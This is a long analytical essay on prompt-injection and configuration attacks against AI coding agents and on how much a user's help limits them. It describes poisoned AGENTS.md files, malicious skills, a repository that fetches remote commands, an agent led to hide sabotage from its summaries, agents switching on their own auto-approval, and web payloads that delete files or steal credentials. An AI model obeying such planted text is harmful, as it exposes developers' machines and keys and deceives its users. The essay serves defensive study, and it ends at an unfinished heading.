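# Real-world attacks on AI coding agents, and how far the need for a user's help limits them

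## Coding agents, hidden instructions and what counts as an attack in the wild

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming tasks by reading and editing files and running commands, not only by suggesting code. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) classifies such tools as a third generation, after code completion (from about 2020) and chat assistants (from 2022). A developer can reject a bad line of code suggested by a completion tool, but an agent may run a bad command before the developer can stop it.

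Much of the security research on coding agents concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an AI system reads material containing hidden instructions and may follow them as if its user had given them. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger published a new flaw every day, in Codex, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code, Copilot and other products, and most of his attacks began with text the system should not have trusted, as Willison recounted in *The Summer of Johann* (2025). These were proofs of concept with no real victims. It is harder to establish whether criminals attack working developers this way, and how far attackers are limited by usually needing the developer to bring in the material that contains the instructions.

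### One ordinary task

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "fix the failing tests". According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent will probably run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The language model itself only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into commands and returns the results, which the model uses to choose its next step. One request can lead to dozens of steps. Claude Code can run any command that the developer could run in the same terminal, so it can also access any passwords and keys that the developer's account can access.

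The developer wrote only four words of the model's input. The rest came from other sources: colleagues' code, strangers' code in the packages the project uses, comments, error messages and the project's README. On another task, the agent might open a web page, a bug report or a Slack message. Even a filename can contain an instruction. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in the coding tool Windsurf, which copied filenames into the model's prompt.

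Some of this material exists to instruct the agent. A rules file is a text file, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that tells the agent how to work in a project. Claude Code loads such a file at the start of every session. A skill is a downloadable folder of instructions that gives an agent a new ability and may include scripts for it to run. According to ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy*, the skill format came from Anthropic, which published it as an open standard in late 2025. An MCP server is a program that connects an agent to outside tools or data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol.

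Two controls help protect the developer's machine from this material. The first is the trust prompt, a dialog where the user says whether they trust a project folder, normally shown once per folder. After that, the tool may also require approval for individual actions. In Claude Code's manual mode, a person confirms file edits and most commands. Under auto-approval, commands run without a person confirming each one. Anthropic now starts interactive terminal sessions in a version of auto-approval called auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the developer's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe.

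### Why the model mixes up instructions and reading matter

Engineers have largely solved a similar problem in ordinary software. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this by having the application send its own command separately from the user's text, so that the database can't interpret the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such separation to enforce. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), which includes both the developer's request and the stranger's README, and predicts the next token. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged go-between that an outsider can trick into using its privileges,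 and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever remove the flaw completely.

Model developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that identify it as the user's words, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give the user's words more authority than a web page. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model keeps these roles distinct internally. They took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each one in every role tag in turn, and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag was in use. Because the words were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only from the tags' effect on that activity.

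They then ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening. It gave text in the style of the model's private reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with the tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation inside tags that marked it as the user's. The classification depended on the text's style, and changing the tags had almost no effect.

That result comes from one conversation with one small open model, though the researchers found the same pattern in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is only a correlation, but when the researchers reworded forged reasoning to remove its characteristic style while keeping its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that style is part of the cause.

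Models refuse many injected commands, though the rate varies a great deal between tests. Ye and colleagues worry that if a model refuses because it recognises familiar attacks, and not because it keeps track of who is speaking, a new wording can get through. Product designers add further defences. For most web pages, Claude Code uses a separate model call to read the page and gives the agent that call's answer instead of the raw text. Anthropic still tells users that "no system is completely immune" to attack.

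A coding agent that could always tell who was speaking could still follow a planted rules file, because the product gives that file authority. In October 2026 the firm Forever Security described a malicious AGENTS.md file, disguised as a dull set of engineering guidelines, that worked against Codex. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the firm's researchers argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instructions file in its folder is doing its job. Their argument is right about the model but goes a little far, because a tool could at least check where such a file came from.

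### Four levels of evidence

People use "in the wild" for anything from a suspicious file on a public website to an emptied bank account, so we sort these cases into four levels.

| Level | What has happened | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | A payload exists where an agent might meet it | The file, page or package itself |
| Delivered | An agent received it | A session record that contains the text |
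| Obeyed | The agent acted on it | The agent's commands, matched to the text |
| Harmful | Damage followed | Stolen data in use, altered code, money gone |

In an invented case, a security company finds a skill for formatting invoices in a public registry. The skill contains instructions for the agent to send cloud passwords to an unknown server. The company announces that the skill is stealing developers' passwords, but so far it has shown only that somebody planted it. The registry counts 900 downloads, but some of those came from automated scanners, and a downloaded skill's instructions may not have reached a model. Claude Code, for example, loads a skill's full text only when a task calls for it.

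Then three developers come forward. The first one's session record shows that the agent read the instructions and declined to follow them, which confirms only that the instructions were delivered. At the second developer's firm, the agent ran the command, but a firewall blocked the connection. The third finds that a stranger used her password the next day to rent servers at her employer's expense. Only her case reaches the fourth level, and we can't infer from it how many of the other 897 downloads ended the same way.

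Reports of real attacks should be read the same way. The AGENTS.md file that Forever described was found on a customer's computer. It contained instructions for an agent to install a malicious package, and Forever's software blocked the attack. The file had therefore reached a computer outside a laboratory, and an agent had probably obeyed it at least partly, since there seems to have been an installation to stop. Forever reports no damage to that customer. It also reports that Codex ran the malware "in more than 90% of attempts", but those attempts were Forever's own tests, most of them with a harmless stand-in for the package. The figure describes how Codex behaves once the file is in place. It can't be used to estimate the number of victims, because nobody knows how many computers have had such a file on them.

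Academic writing makes the same mistake. Liu and colleagues write that the threat from malicious shared files "is already materializing in the wild", citing a scan of public skill registries by the security company Snyk. Such a scan can show that malicious skills were planted, but it contains no agent sessions, so it can't show that an attack got to the later levels. Proofs of concept have the opposite limitation. They show an agent obeying the attacker's instructions, sometimes spectacularly, but the researcher supplied both the attacker and the victim.

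### Four kinds of attack under one headline

In the attacks described so far, the attacker writes text to misdirect a model, and the attack works only if the model acts on it. News coverage regularly groups three other things with these attacks.

Project configuration can make a coding agent run code without any decision by the model. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) documents this in two products. A project's settings can define a local MCP server, which is a process that the agent starts on the developer's machine. In Datadog's tests, Codex started such a server as soon as the user had trusted the folder. In Claude Code, project settings could redirect the tool's automatic start-up checks to a program inside the repository. Both routes worked before the developer had typed anything, and neither needed a response from the model or an approved command. Liu and colleagues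 mention an earlier Claude Code flaw in which a configuration file ran code before the trust prompt appeared.

Criminals already use this route. Datadog cites three malicious packages on npm, the public library of JavaScript code. They installed Claude Code hooks (actions the tool performs automatically at set moments), so the attacker's code ran whenever someone reopened the project. Datadog also cites the Contagious Interview campaign, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone a project and trust it. The code then ran through a task in the editor Visual Studio Code, without needing an AI model.

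Vendors and researchers disagree about whether code that runs after the trust prompt is a product flaw. Anthropic and Microsoft rejected Forever's reports about the browsers built into their coding tools, saying the user had trusted the folder. Forever's Gal Weizman replied in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) that an agent is unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Datadog advises treating the decision to trust a project like running its setup script, which is probably the safest way to interpret the prompt whichever side is right.

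Malware can also use an installed agent as its own tool. NVIDIA built a proof of concept in which a malicious software library checked whether it was running under Codex and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md file. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the developer's programs and leave the change out of the agent's summaries. This text misdirects the model, but only after the developer's machine has run hostile code, which could have done plenty of damage without an agent. Using the agent helps the attacker hide the sabotage, because the change arrives as part of work the developer asked for.

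Finally, an attacker can tamper with the release of a coding product. On October 29, 2026, a modified version of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours on the marketplace that serves the Cursor editor. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, planted a login key for the attacker and opened a connection to the attacker's server. Cursor said that up to 5,000 users were affected, but that a key step in setting up remote access would have failed on most machines, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust and install. It didn't involve the model and would have worked much the same in an extension without one.

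The four kinds of attack need different remedies. A model that never followed a planted instruction would still not have stopped the npm hooks or the tampered extension. Counting all four kinds together overstates how often attackers have misled a model, and may also hide how exposed developers are to simpler attacks.

Some attacks cross these boundaries, starting as attacks on the model and continuing through configuration. In Forever's tests, the AGENTS.md file led Codex to change its settings for the whole computer, and every new session then ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened. Rehberger's demonstrations against Copilot and the coding tool Amp worked similarly. Injected text led the agent to edit a settings file, and in Copilot's case the edit switched on auto-approval. It seems best to classify such cases by their first step, since that is where the attacker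 needed to fool a model.

Agents that attack other people's systems are a separate case, because the agent is the source of the attack rather than its target.

### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

Attacks on the model could be common and successful without producing a long list of known victims, for several reasons.

A misled agent can be hard to detect because it works under the developer's own account, with the developer's tools, and its commands resemble its normal ones. *Codex Red*, from the security firm Huntress, illustrates the difficulty with a case that did not involve prompt injection. A developer was using Codex to build applications and to investigate strange behaviour on a Linux machine that criminals had broken into. Huntress's analysts found that Codex's commands looked "remarkably similar" to an attacker's reconnaissance, and they had to go through the Codex session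 logs and chat history and match timestamps to separate the two. The intruders had also deleted more than 40 log files, and the analysts worked out the likely way in, a flaw in ordinary web software, only when the rebuilt machine was infected again.

In that case there were at least two sets of commands to separate. After a prompt injection there may be only one, since the agent the developer started also ran the attacker's command. An investigator would need both the session record and the text containing the injected instructions, which its author may since have changed or taken down. Claude Code saves session records as plain files on the developer's machine, where an intruder with the developer's privileges could delete them. David C advises organisations to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs and outputs, but a freelance programmer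 with a laptop is unlikely to do so.

Victims also have little reason to publish. A developer whose keys leak can replace them and tell nobody. Where the law requires a company to report a breach, the duty generally concerns the data that leaked, so the company can truthfully report "compromised credentials" without mentioning that an agent sent them after following instructions in a README.

Most public reports of attacks come from firms that sell monitoring, and they find attacks where they have customers and sensors. Forever's researchers said they caught their case "because we were watching the agent, not the user". Even then, nobody knew how the file had reached the computer, and the npm campaign behind the package had gone unnoticed for about two years. Because these firms have a commercial reason to publicise each find, the public record probably includes a good share of the attacks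 they see but very few others.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each successful attack has an independent one-in-twenty chance of ever becoming public. Ten successful attacks would then leave no public trace about 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of 10), while sixty would leave none only about 5% of the time. A lack of public reports would therefore be strong evidence against sixty attacks but hardly any evidence against ten. This conclusion depends on the one-in-twenty figure, which nobody has measured.

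Some attacks are also more likely to become public than others. The tampered extension reached a public marketplace with thousands of potential victims, and it was gone within the day. An attack that plants an instruction for one company's agent and steals one key is much more likely to go publicly unreported.

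## Why an attacker usually needs the user's help

To steal a key through a company's agent, an attacker must first get a hidden instruction to that agent. The attacker can prepare a poisoned asset, which is a repository, package, rules file, skill, web page or message written to misdirect an agent or to run code through it. But a poisoned repository has no effect on a developer who never opens it. Delivery is user-mediated when the attack works only if a user obtains the asset and gives an agent access to it.

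The argument for worrying less about such attacks starts from the fact that the attacker controls only the first step, making the asset. A user then has to find it, fetch it, open it with a coding agent and accept the trust prompt, and the agent has to follow the attacker's instructions. Some potential victims drop out at each of these steps, so the attack should harm far fewer people than it could in principle.

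### A clean-looking repository

In June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI products, published a proof of concept against Claude Code. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a repository with ordinary setup notes and a program that does not work until someone initialises it. The program's error message gives the command to use. That command starts a script, which fetches a line of text from an internet record the attacker controls and executes it. In the demonstration, the text opened a connection that let the attacker run commands on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges.

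The harmful line was never in the repository, so neither a scanner nor Claude Code could have read it there. But a script that executes whatever it downloads is a familiar warning sign, and a careful reviewer might well have questioned it. Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that every file passes review therefore seems too strong.

The developer in this story copies the repository's link and asks Claude Code to get the project running. Claude Code carries out the remaining steps, including running the suggested command when it encounters the error. But someone must first put the link where the developer will see it, and the developer must want to try the project.

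Hall and Engelbrecht don't mention the trust prompt, which Anthropic says Claude Code shows when a user starts an interactive session in a folder they haven't trusted. A developer who downloads the project first and then starts the agent inside it would have to accept the prompt. A developer who starts the agent in a folder they already trust and has it fetch the project may never see the prompt. In manual mode, the developer would also have to approve the installation and the setup command. Hall and Engelbrecht say that nobody had to approve a suspicious command, but this could be true even if the developer had to approve the setup command, because it looked routine.

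Hall and Engelbrecht give no count of trials, so their demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often. A developer who followed the same notes by hand would have run the same command, with the same result. But using the agent skips the steps where the developer might have opened the script and read it. They want agents to show the user what a setup command will run, including anything its scripts fetch, which would give the developer that chance again.

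### How little the user may have to do

The developer in 0DIN's case at least chose the project. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight anonymized coding agents and recorded what a user had to do before hidden text reached the model. Its passive outside attacker can't touch the victim's machine, and waits for the user or the agent to retrieve something from a source he controls.

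How much the user had to do varied widely. The user has to connect a malicious MCP server, but its text then enters the model's input without any notice. All eight agents loaded rules files from the project folder, and seven did so without telling the user. Three agents sent the model the contents of whatever file the user had open. Three sent it a list of the project's files, so an attacker could put an instruction in a filename.

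With the filename route, the user may not select the poisoned asset. Software projects often include modules that other people maintain. In one of Lee and colleagues' scenarios, a harmless project depends on a malicious module, and the user sets up the project with its modules in the normal way. The user may have checked the project and had good reasons to trust it without knowing about the module. Similarly, in a web search, the user asks a question but the agent may choose which pages to read.

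An attacker may need the user to install a stranger's server, or only to open a file, which is a much smaller step.

### Putting numbers on the argument

The steps can be written as a product:

expected compromises = people reached × share who open the asset with an agent × share of those who trust it × share of those agents that obey

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker posts a poisoned repository in a chat group for 200 programmers. If 30% of them open it with a coding agent, 90% of those accept the trust prompt, and half of the agents then follow its malicious instructions, the attacker can expect to compromise 200 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 27 machines.

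If every user opened the repository and trusted it, the expected total would be 200 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 100. In this example, the human steps cut the damage by less than a factor of four, and the attacker could make up the difference by posting in three more groups of the same size. The number of people reached matters more. If the link went to 20,000 similar programmers and the shares stayed the same, the expected total would be 2,700.

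Nearly all of the reduction comes from the 70% of people who never opened the repository. Without the trust prompt the total would be 30, so the prompt protects three people. The share who open the repository depends on how they came across it. A job applicant with a test assignment due tomorrow will almost certainly open it. If the attacker instead sends the link to strangers and three in a thousand open it, the expected total from 200 people is 0.27, and the human steps have cut the damage about 370-fold. Anyone who claims in general that the need for a user makes these attacks minor, or that it hardly matters, is assuming some value for this share.

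Researchers can estimate the last share, the proportion of agents that obey, in a laboratory. The users' shares depend on who the users are, what they want and who sent the link, which researchers can't reproduce in a laboratory. Combining the two kinds of figure is also risky, because the formula is right only if each share refers to the people who got through the previous step. People who readily open strangers' projects may also be the ones who run their agents under auto-approval. If so, a success rate from a test with cautious settings would understate the attacker's chances with the people who open the repository.

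### An agent that anyone can message

Some organisations run unattended agents that start on an event such as a new bug report. If strangers can file bug reports, they can give the agent text without a user bringing it in (direct delivery). There is also nobody to accept a trust prompt, and Anthropic has documented that Claude Code's trust check is off in non-interactive runs.

The odds change because the attacker can try again. Suppose each message has a 5% chance, again an invented figure, of making the agent do what the attacker wants. One message will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of fifty independent messages succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The attacker can make another attempt here by submitting another bug report, whereas a second attempt on the same developer with 0DIN's repository requires that developer to open something again.

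Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent. The 5% could be an average over very different agents. For example, the message might work half the time on one agent in ten and never on the rest. Fifty messages to an agent picked at random would then succeed at least once in only about 10% of cases, because repetition doesn't help against the other 90% of agents. Dependence can also help the attacker, who can see why an attempt failed and reword the next one if the agent replies in public.

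Someone may also notice a failed attempt and switch the agent off. If each failure has a one-in-ten chance of leading to this, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding in fifty independent tries falls from 92% to about 34%. Even modest vigilance therefore greatly reduces the risk, but the attacker is still far more likely to succeed than with one message, and can still choose the target.

### How vendors use the argument

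Vendors fixed some of the findings that Lee and colleagues reported, but classed others as intended behaviour and would not change them. Lee and colleagues say the vendors rejected these largely because the study's threat model has the user start the attack. They don't say how many findings the vendors rejected for this reason.

Anthropic has taken a clearer position. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, described another way for a project's settings to run code once a user had accepted Claude Code's trust prompt. Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. By Adversa's account, Anthropic treats accepting "Yes, I trust this folder" as consent to the project's whole configuration, so only code that runs before the user accepts violates the boundary. Anthropic has been consistent about this, and it patched the flaws reported in Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and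 Claude Code CLI*, which let code run before the user had clicked anything.

VentureBeat sees the same pattern in Anthropic's replies to other security firms, and describes the user's trust decision as Anthropic's security boundary. Anthropic has given a similar answer at least once when the user had only made an ordinary request. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger reported an attack that began when a user asked Claude Code to summarise a web page, and Anthropic told him that the behaviour was working as designed.

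Other vendors require the user's approval at slightly different points. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* says that Codex ignores a project's configuration, hooks and command rules until the user trusts the project. Some restrictions apply even to trusted projects. They can't redirect the user's credentials, for example, and Datadog Security Labs found that Codex makes users review each new or changed hook separately. Anthropic now documents a separate approval prompt for the MCP servers that a project defines, though some sessions skip it.

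Microsoft's Visual Studio Code has the opposite default. It opens a new folder in Restricted Mode, which switches off AI agents and blocks or limits the terminal, automated tasks, debugging and many extensions. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* describes this as protection while the user evaluates unfamiliar code. It also warns that agents could pull in any file, which could "theoretically" lead to prompt injection, so users should review a project for malicious content before trusting it. Google's Gemini CLI may not ask the user at all. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, if the CLI is connected to an editor, it first checks whether the editor trusts the folder, and the editor's setting takes priority. A developer's decision to trust a folder in the editor can therefore also count as consent for the agent.

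These vendors agree that the user decides and that the decision can have significant consequences. Adversa accepts Anthropic's right to draw the boundary where it did, but objects that the prompt doesn't tell users what they are agreeing to. PromptArmor, another security firm, has raised a similar concern about Codex.

### What a severity score counts

The idea that an attack is less serious if it needs a user's help is much older than coding agents. It is part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. One input to the score is user interaction, meaning whether anyone other than the attacker has to take part. Other things being equal, a flaw scores highest when nobody else has to.

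Earlier versions of CVSS offered two values for this input, None and Required. Version 4.0 splits Required into Passive and Active, and CERT/CC's *User Interaction* reproduces the definitions. Interaction is passive if the user's involvement is limited and involuntary and the user doesn't work around any protection. It is active if the user deliberately interacts with the vulnerable system and the attacker's payload, or if their actions defeat a protection. The security company Tenable gives examples of both: a routine login is passive, and switching off a security feature is active.

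Coding agents don't fit these categories very well. The developer in 0DIN's example deliberately asked the agent to set up the attacker's project, which points to active interaction. But the developer didn't know that a payload existed, and the agent took the step that ran it. If a developer asks a general question and the agent happens to read a poisoned page, passive seems to fit better. Scorers could reasonably disagree about many of the cases in between.

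A larger problem is that the metric measures whether a user has to act, and in version 4.0 roughly how deliberately, but not how likely users are to do so. The score is the same whether 90% of developers would take the step or 0.1%. That is a sensible way to describe a flaw, but it is a mistake to read a lower score as a forecast of few victims.

Anthropic has treated as serious at least one flaw that outsiders could exploit without a user's help. A faulty permission check in its Claude Code tool for GitHub let anyone reach an unattended agent by opening an issue. Anthropic patched the flaw, rated it 7.8 under CVSS version 4.0 and paid a $4,800 bounty, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, classes a score of 7.8 as High under earlier versions of CVSS. Since Adversa's report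 was refused, the need for a user's help seems to have made a difference. But the permission check had also failed to work as Anthropic designed it, which a vendor would probably have fixed anyway.

### Objections

In reply to the vendors, Lee and colleagues point out that people trigger these attacks through conventional actions, such as searching the web and cloning repositories. Datadog gives similar examples, none of which is a lapse by the user: a take-home task for a job interview, an open-source project that needs debugging, and a sample application from a new supplier. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* calls the habit of cloning unfamiliar code "old and reasonable", because developers expect to look inside a project before they run it.

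Coding agents make it harder to read an unfamiliar project before trusting it. In Visual Studio Code, users must trust a project before an agent can help them read it, because Restricted Mode disables agents. Checking by hand is also hard. Datadog notes that a reviewer has to find every place an attacker could hide something, when the attacker needs only one, and says that deciding which repositories to trust may be impossible.

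This objection rebuts any suggestion that victims are to blame, and it is a reason to assume that nearly all users accept the trust prompt. It does less to weaken the claim that needing the user's help limits the number of victims. Even though developers clone repositories all the time, an attacker still has to get them to notice and choose the malicious one, which they hardly ever do.

An attack that needs a user's help can still be a big problem. Phishing is one, even though a user has to open the email and act on it. But phishing is common partly because a million emails cost very little to send and each recipient needs only a few seconds to respond. A poisoned repository needs somebody who writes software and is willing to spend some time on a stranger's project, so there are fewer potential victims and each has to do more. However, developers' machines often hold keys to their employers'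 systems, so an attacker may need far fewer victims.

Trojanised packages are a closer match. A developer chooses a package once, and later versions may arrive through routine updates without anyone making a new decision, so the choice that let the attacker in could be years old. The tampered Claude Code extension spread in much this way. Sophos recounts a smaller case, in which Claude itself created a malicious package during a security test and uploaded it to PyPI, the public library of Python code. Fifteen outside systems downloaded it in about an hour. One was a security company's scanner that installs new packages automatically, so some downloads have no developer behind them.

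Folder trust can become outdated in the same way, since the user normally grants it only once. If someone later takes over the project and adds a poisoned file, the user's next update may bring in that file under the trust the user granted when the project was harmless.

A single asset can also reach many people. Hall and Engelbrecht write that one link in a job advertisement, tutorial or Slack message "hits everyone who opens it with Claude Code". The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* repeats the claim and extends it to AI coding tools in general. Both claims require the last two shares in the formula to be 1, meaning that everyone who opens the project trusts it and every agent obeys. One demonstration against Claude Code can't establish either share.

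They are still right about reach. If a popular tutorial sends 20,000 readers to a poisoned project, there will be many victims even if the attack works on only a small share of them. 0DIN's design also lets the attacker change the fetched command at any time without touching the repository. A project could be harmless while it gained users and become malicious later, and reviewers comparing versions of the repository would find no difference. The attacker has to work to earn or steal that popularity, however, and a popular project has more people looking at it, any of whom may raise the alarm.

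### Choosing victims and reaching many cheaply

The need for a user's help limits an attacker most when the target is one particular person. With the invented shares from the chat group, the chance of compromising one named developer with one repository is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 13.5%. If the attempt fails, the attacker needs a new pretext.

An attacker who wants to get into a particular company has much better odds. If the link reaches all thirty developers at a firm and each behaves like the average member of the chat group, the chance that at least one machine is compromised is 1 − 0.865^30, or about 99%. This assumes that the thirty decide independently, but in an office one suspicious colleague might warn the others. Still, an attack that would probably fail against any one developer can be a serious risk to a company with many.

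Attackers can improve their odds with an individual by putting in effort, as the fake recruiters of the Contagious Interview campaign did. This gives them some choice of victim, but somebody has to find each candidate and keep up the pretence. Posting a link in public is easier, but the attacker can't control who opens it. Relying on users to deliver an attack therefore tends to force attackers to choose between picking their victims and reaching many people easily. An unattended agent that accepts messages from strangers removes that constraint, because the attacker can pick the organisation and send fifty messages with almost no effort.

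The need for the user's help also doesn't protect a developer who has already opened the project. In the chat-group example, 27 of the 200 people were compromised, but most of the 200 never opened the link. Of the 54 who opened the repository and trusted it, half were compromised.

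## Scans of web pages and skill registries

The chat-group example used invented figures, partly because researchers can't easily observe what developers do with a stranger's link. Several teams have had more success searching public web pages, or the registries where people share skills, and counting the payloads they found. These counts show only that payloads were planted, the first of the four levels of evidence, but they give some idea of what attackers are trying to do.

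### Google's search of the public web

*AI threats in the wild*, published by Google in April 2026, describes a search of Common Crawl, an archive of the public web whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. The researchers first looked for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were harmless, because research papers and security blogs quote these phrases when explaining prompt injection. Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage as part of the page's own argument or out of place, and people reviewed the results.

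Most of the remaining injections had fairly harmless aims. Some were pranks. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* gives the example of invisible text instructing AI assistants to tweet like a bird. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Others wanted to keep AI agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.

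Google classed two kinds of injection as malicious: attempts to steal data and commands to delete all the files on a user's machine. It found only a small number of data-theft attempts, and these were cruder than the other injections. According to SecurityWeek, some contained instructions to collect credentials and email them to a given address. The one example Google reproduced was a site author's experiment. Google saw few attacks that used the data-theft prompts security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used that research at scale. It thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and mostly came from individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

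Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google published the percentage without the counts, which makes it hard to interpret. A rise from 50 pages to 66 could easily be chance, but a rise from 5,000 to 6,600 almost certainly would not be. Even a large rise could come from one owner adding a line to every page of a big site.

Google expects more attacks because AI systems are now more capable, which makes them more valuable targets, and because attackers have started to automate their work with agents, which lowers their costs. In its account, injection used to be difficult, and a misled AI system often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions reliably. Google's reasoning is plausible, and it applies especially to coding agents because they can run commands. But it is a forecast, and the 32% figure is the scan's only evidence for it.

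The search left out most social media because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers. Google said it would cover social media in a separate study.

### How rare the planted pages are

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, estimated how common web pages with prompt injections are, which Google had not done. They processed about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches in groups or one by one. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, and most of the rest were quotations or examples. The injections appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million.

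Site operators planted about 81% of the injections on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that platforms host for other people, such as job adverts, and only 220, under 2%, were in comments and other user posts. An attacker who wants to reach many agents would probably prefer to plant text on someone else's popular site, but the researchers found few such injections.

They also searched two indexes of internet-connected machines, which raised the total to 15,387 injections. More than half were meant to make an AI system produce garbage, and the most common wording was a request for random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyright, and another 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for example by having an AI system include a particular word when it filled in a form.

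Only 13 of the 15,387 were attempts to extract data. Nine of these targeted the AI system's own instructions, and four targeted other secrets. Another 157 contained commands, for example to delete a database or erase a computer's files. A coding agent that ran these commands could do serious damage, but the 157 came from only 24 hosts.

A few site owners can greatly change such totals. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 wordings accounted for 95% of the injections. One wording, a request for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages belonging to just two hosts. If the owner of such a site replaced that request with a destructive command, the number of malicious pages would rise by hundreds because of one person's change. Counting hosts is therefore usually a better way than counting pages to estimate how many people are planting injections. Google's 32% would be more informative with a count of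 hosts.

About half of these injections were in HTTP headers, which are lines that a web server sends ahead of the page and that browsers don't display. Those injections don't reach the model if the agent receives only the text of the page.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, presenting each page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models given the page as plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs, probably because plain text lacks the markup that would show a passage was hidden. The closed commercial models followed it in only 5 of 800 runs. Some of the low rates are misleading because long pages in their original format often exceeded a model's input limit, and the run failed. The models also had no tools in these tests, so the results don't measure how often a coding agent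 would run a planted command.

### Examples from security companies

Security companies have also published examples from their own monitoring. In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, described 12 cases in *Fooling AI Agents*. In April, Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani added 10 more in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*.

One of Unit 42's cases is clearly criminal. A scam page advertising military glasses contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it, using tricks such as invisible characters and several languages. However, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad checker in use. The instructions in its other cases range from sending $5,000 to a PayPal account to printing the word "cabbage" five million times.

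Unit 42 has little information on which injections succeed, so it rates their severity by what they are meant to achieve. A hidden comment telling an AI system to delete its database counts as critical, even if nobody expected it to work. Instructions to destroy data make up 14.2% of Unit 42's detections, whereas commands of every kind make up only about 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Unit 42 counted what its own monitoring picked up and doesn't give the total number of detections.

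Sewani's most relevant example for coding agents is a command on a web page to delete what looks like a backup directory. He suggests that Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code could find it while doing research for a developer. That is possible, but he presents no evidence that any of them did. He also concludes that every case ends with a real-world action, but he shows only the text on ten pages, which is far from enough to support that conclusion.

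Some of the ten may not be attacks. Sewani classifies one as an attempt to steal an API key, a password that programs use. But the same text contains an instruction not to reveal "the flag", which is the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking competition. Its author may just have been trying to stop contestants from solving a puzzle with AI. Another payload is labeled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as camouflage, though it could be a joke.

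The PayPal injection appears in both companies' lists, so adding up published examples would count some twice. The companies also seem more alarmed than their evidence warrants. Unit 42 writes that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique, and Sewani thinks that shared wording across sites suggests organised tooling. But shared wording could also come from people copying jokes from one another. Khodayari and colleagues saw the same kind of repetition in a much larger collection and found no evidence of coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

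Two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler look more purposeful. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the attackers first pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them. One set of pages impersonated a cryptocurrency service, and the other posed as software documentation as part of a payment scam. Coding agents often look up documentation, so they are much more likely to come across a fake documentation page than a prank on someone's personal site.

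### Testing 98,380 skills

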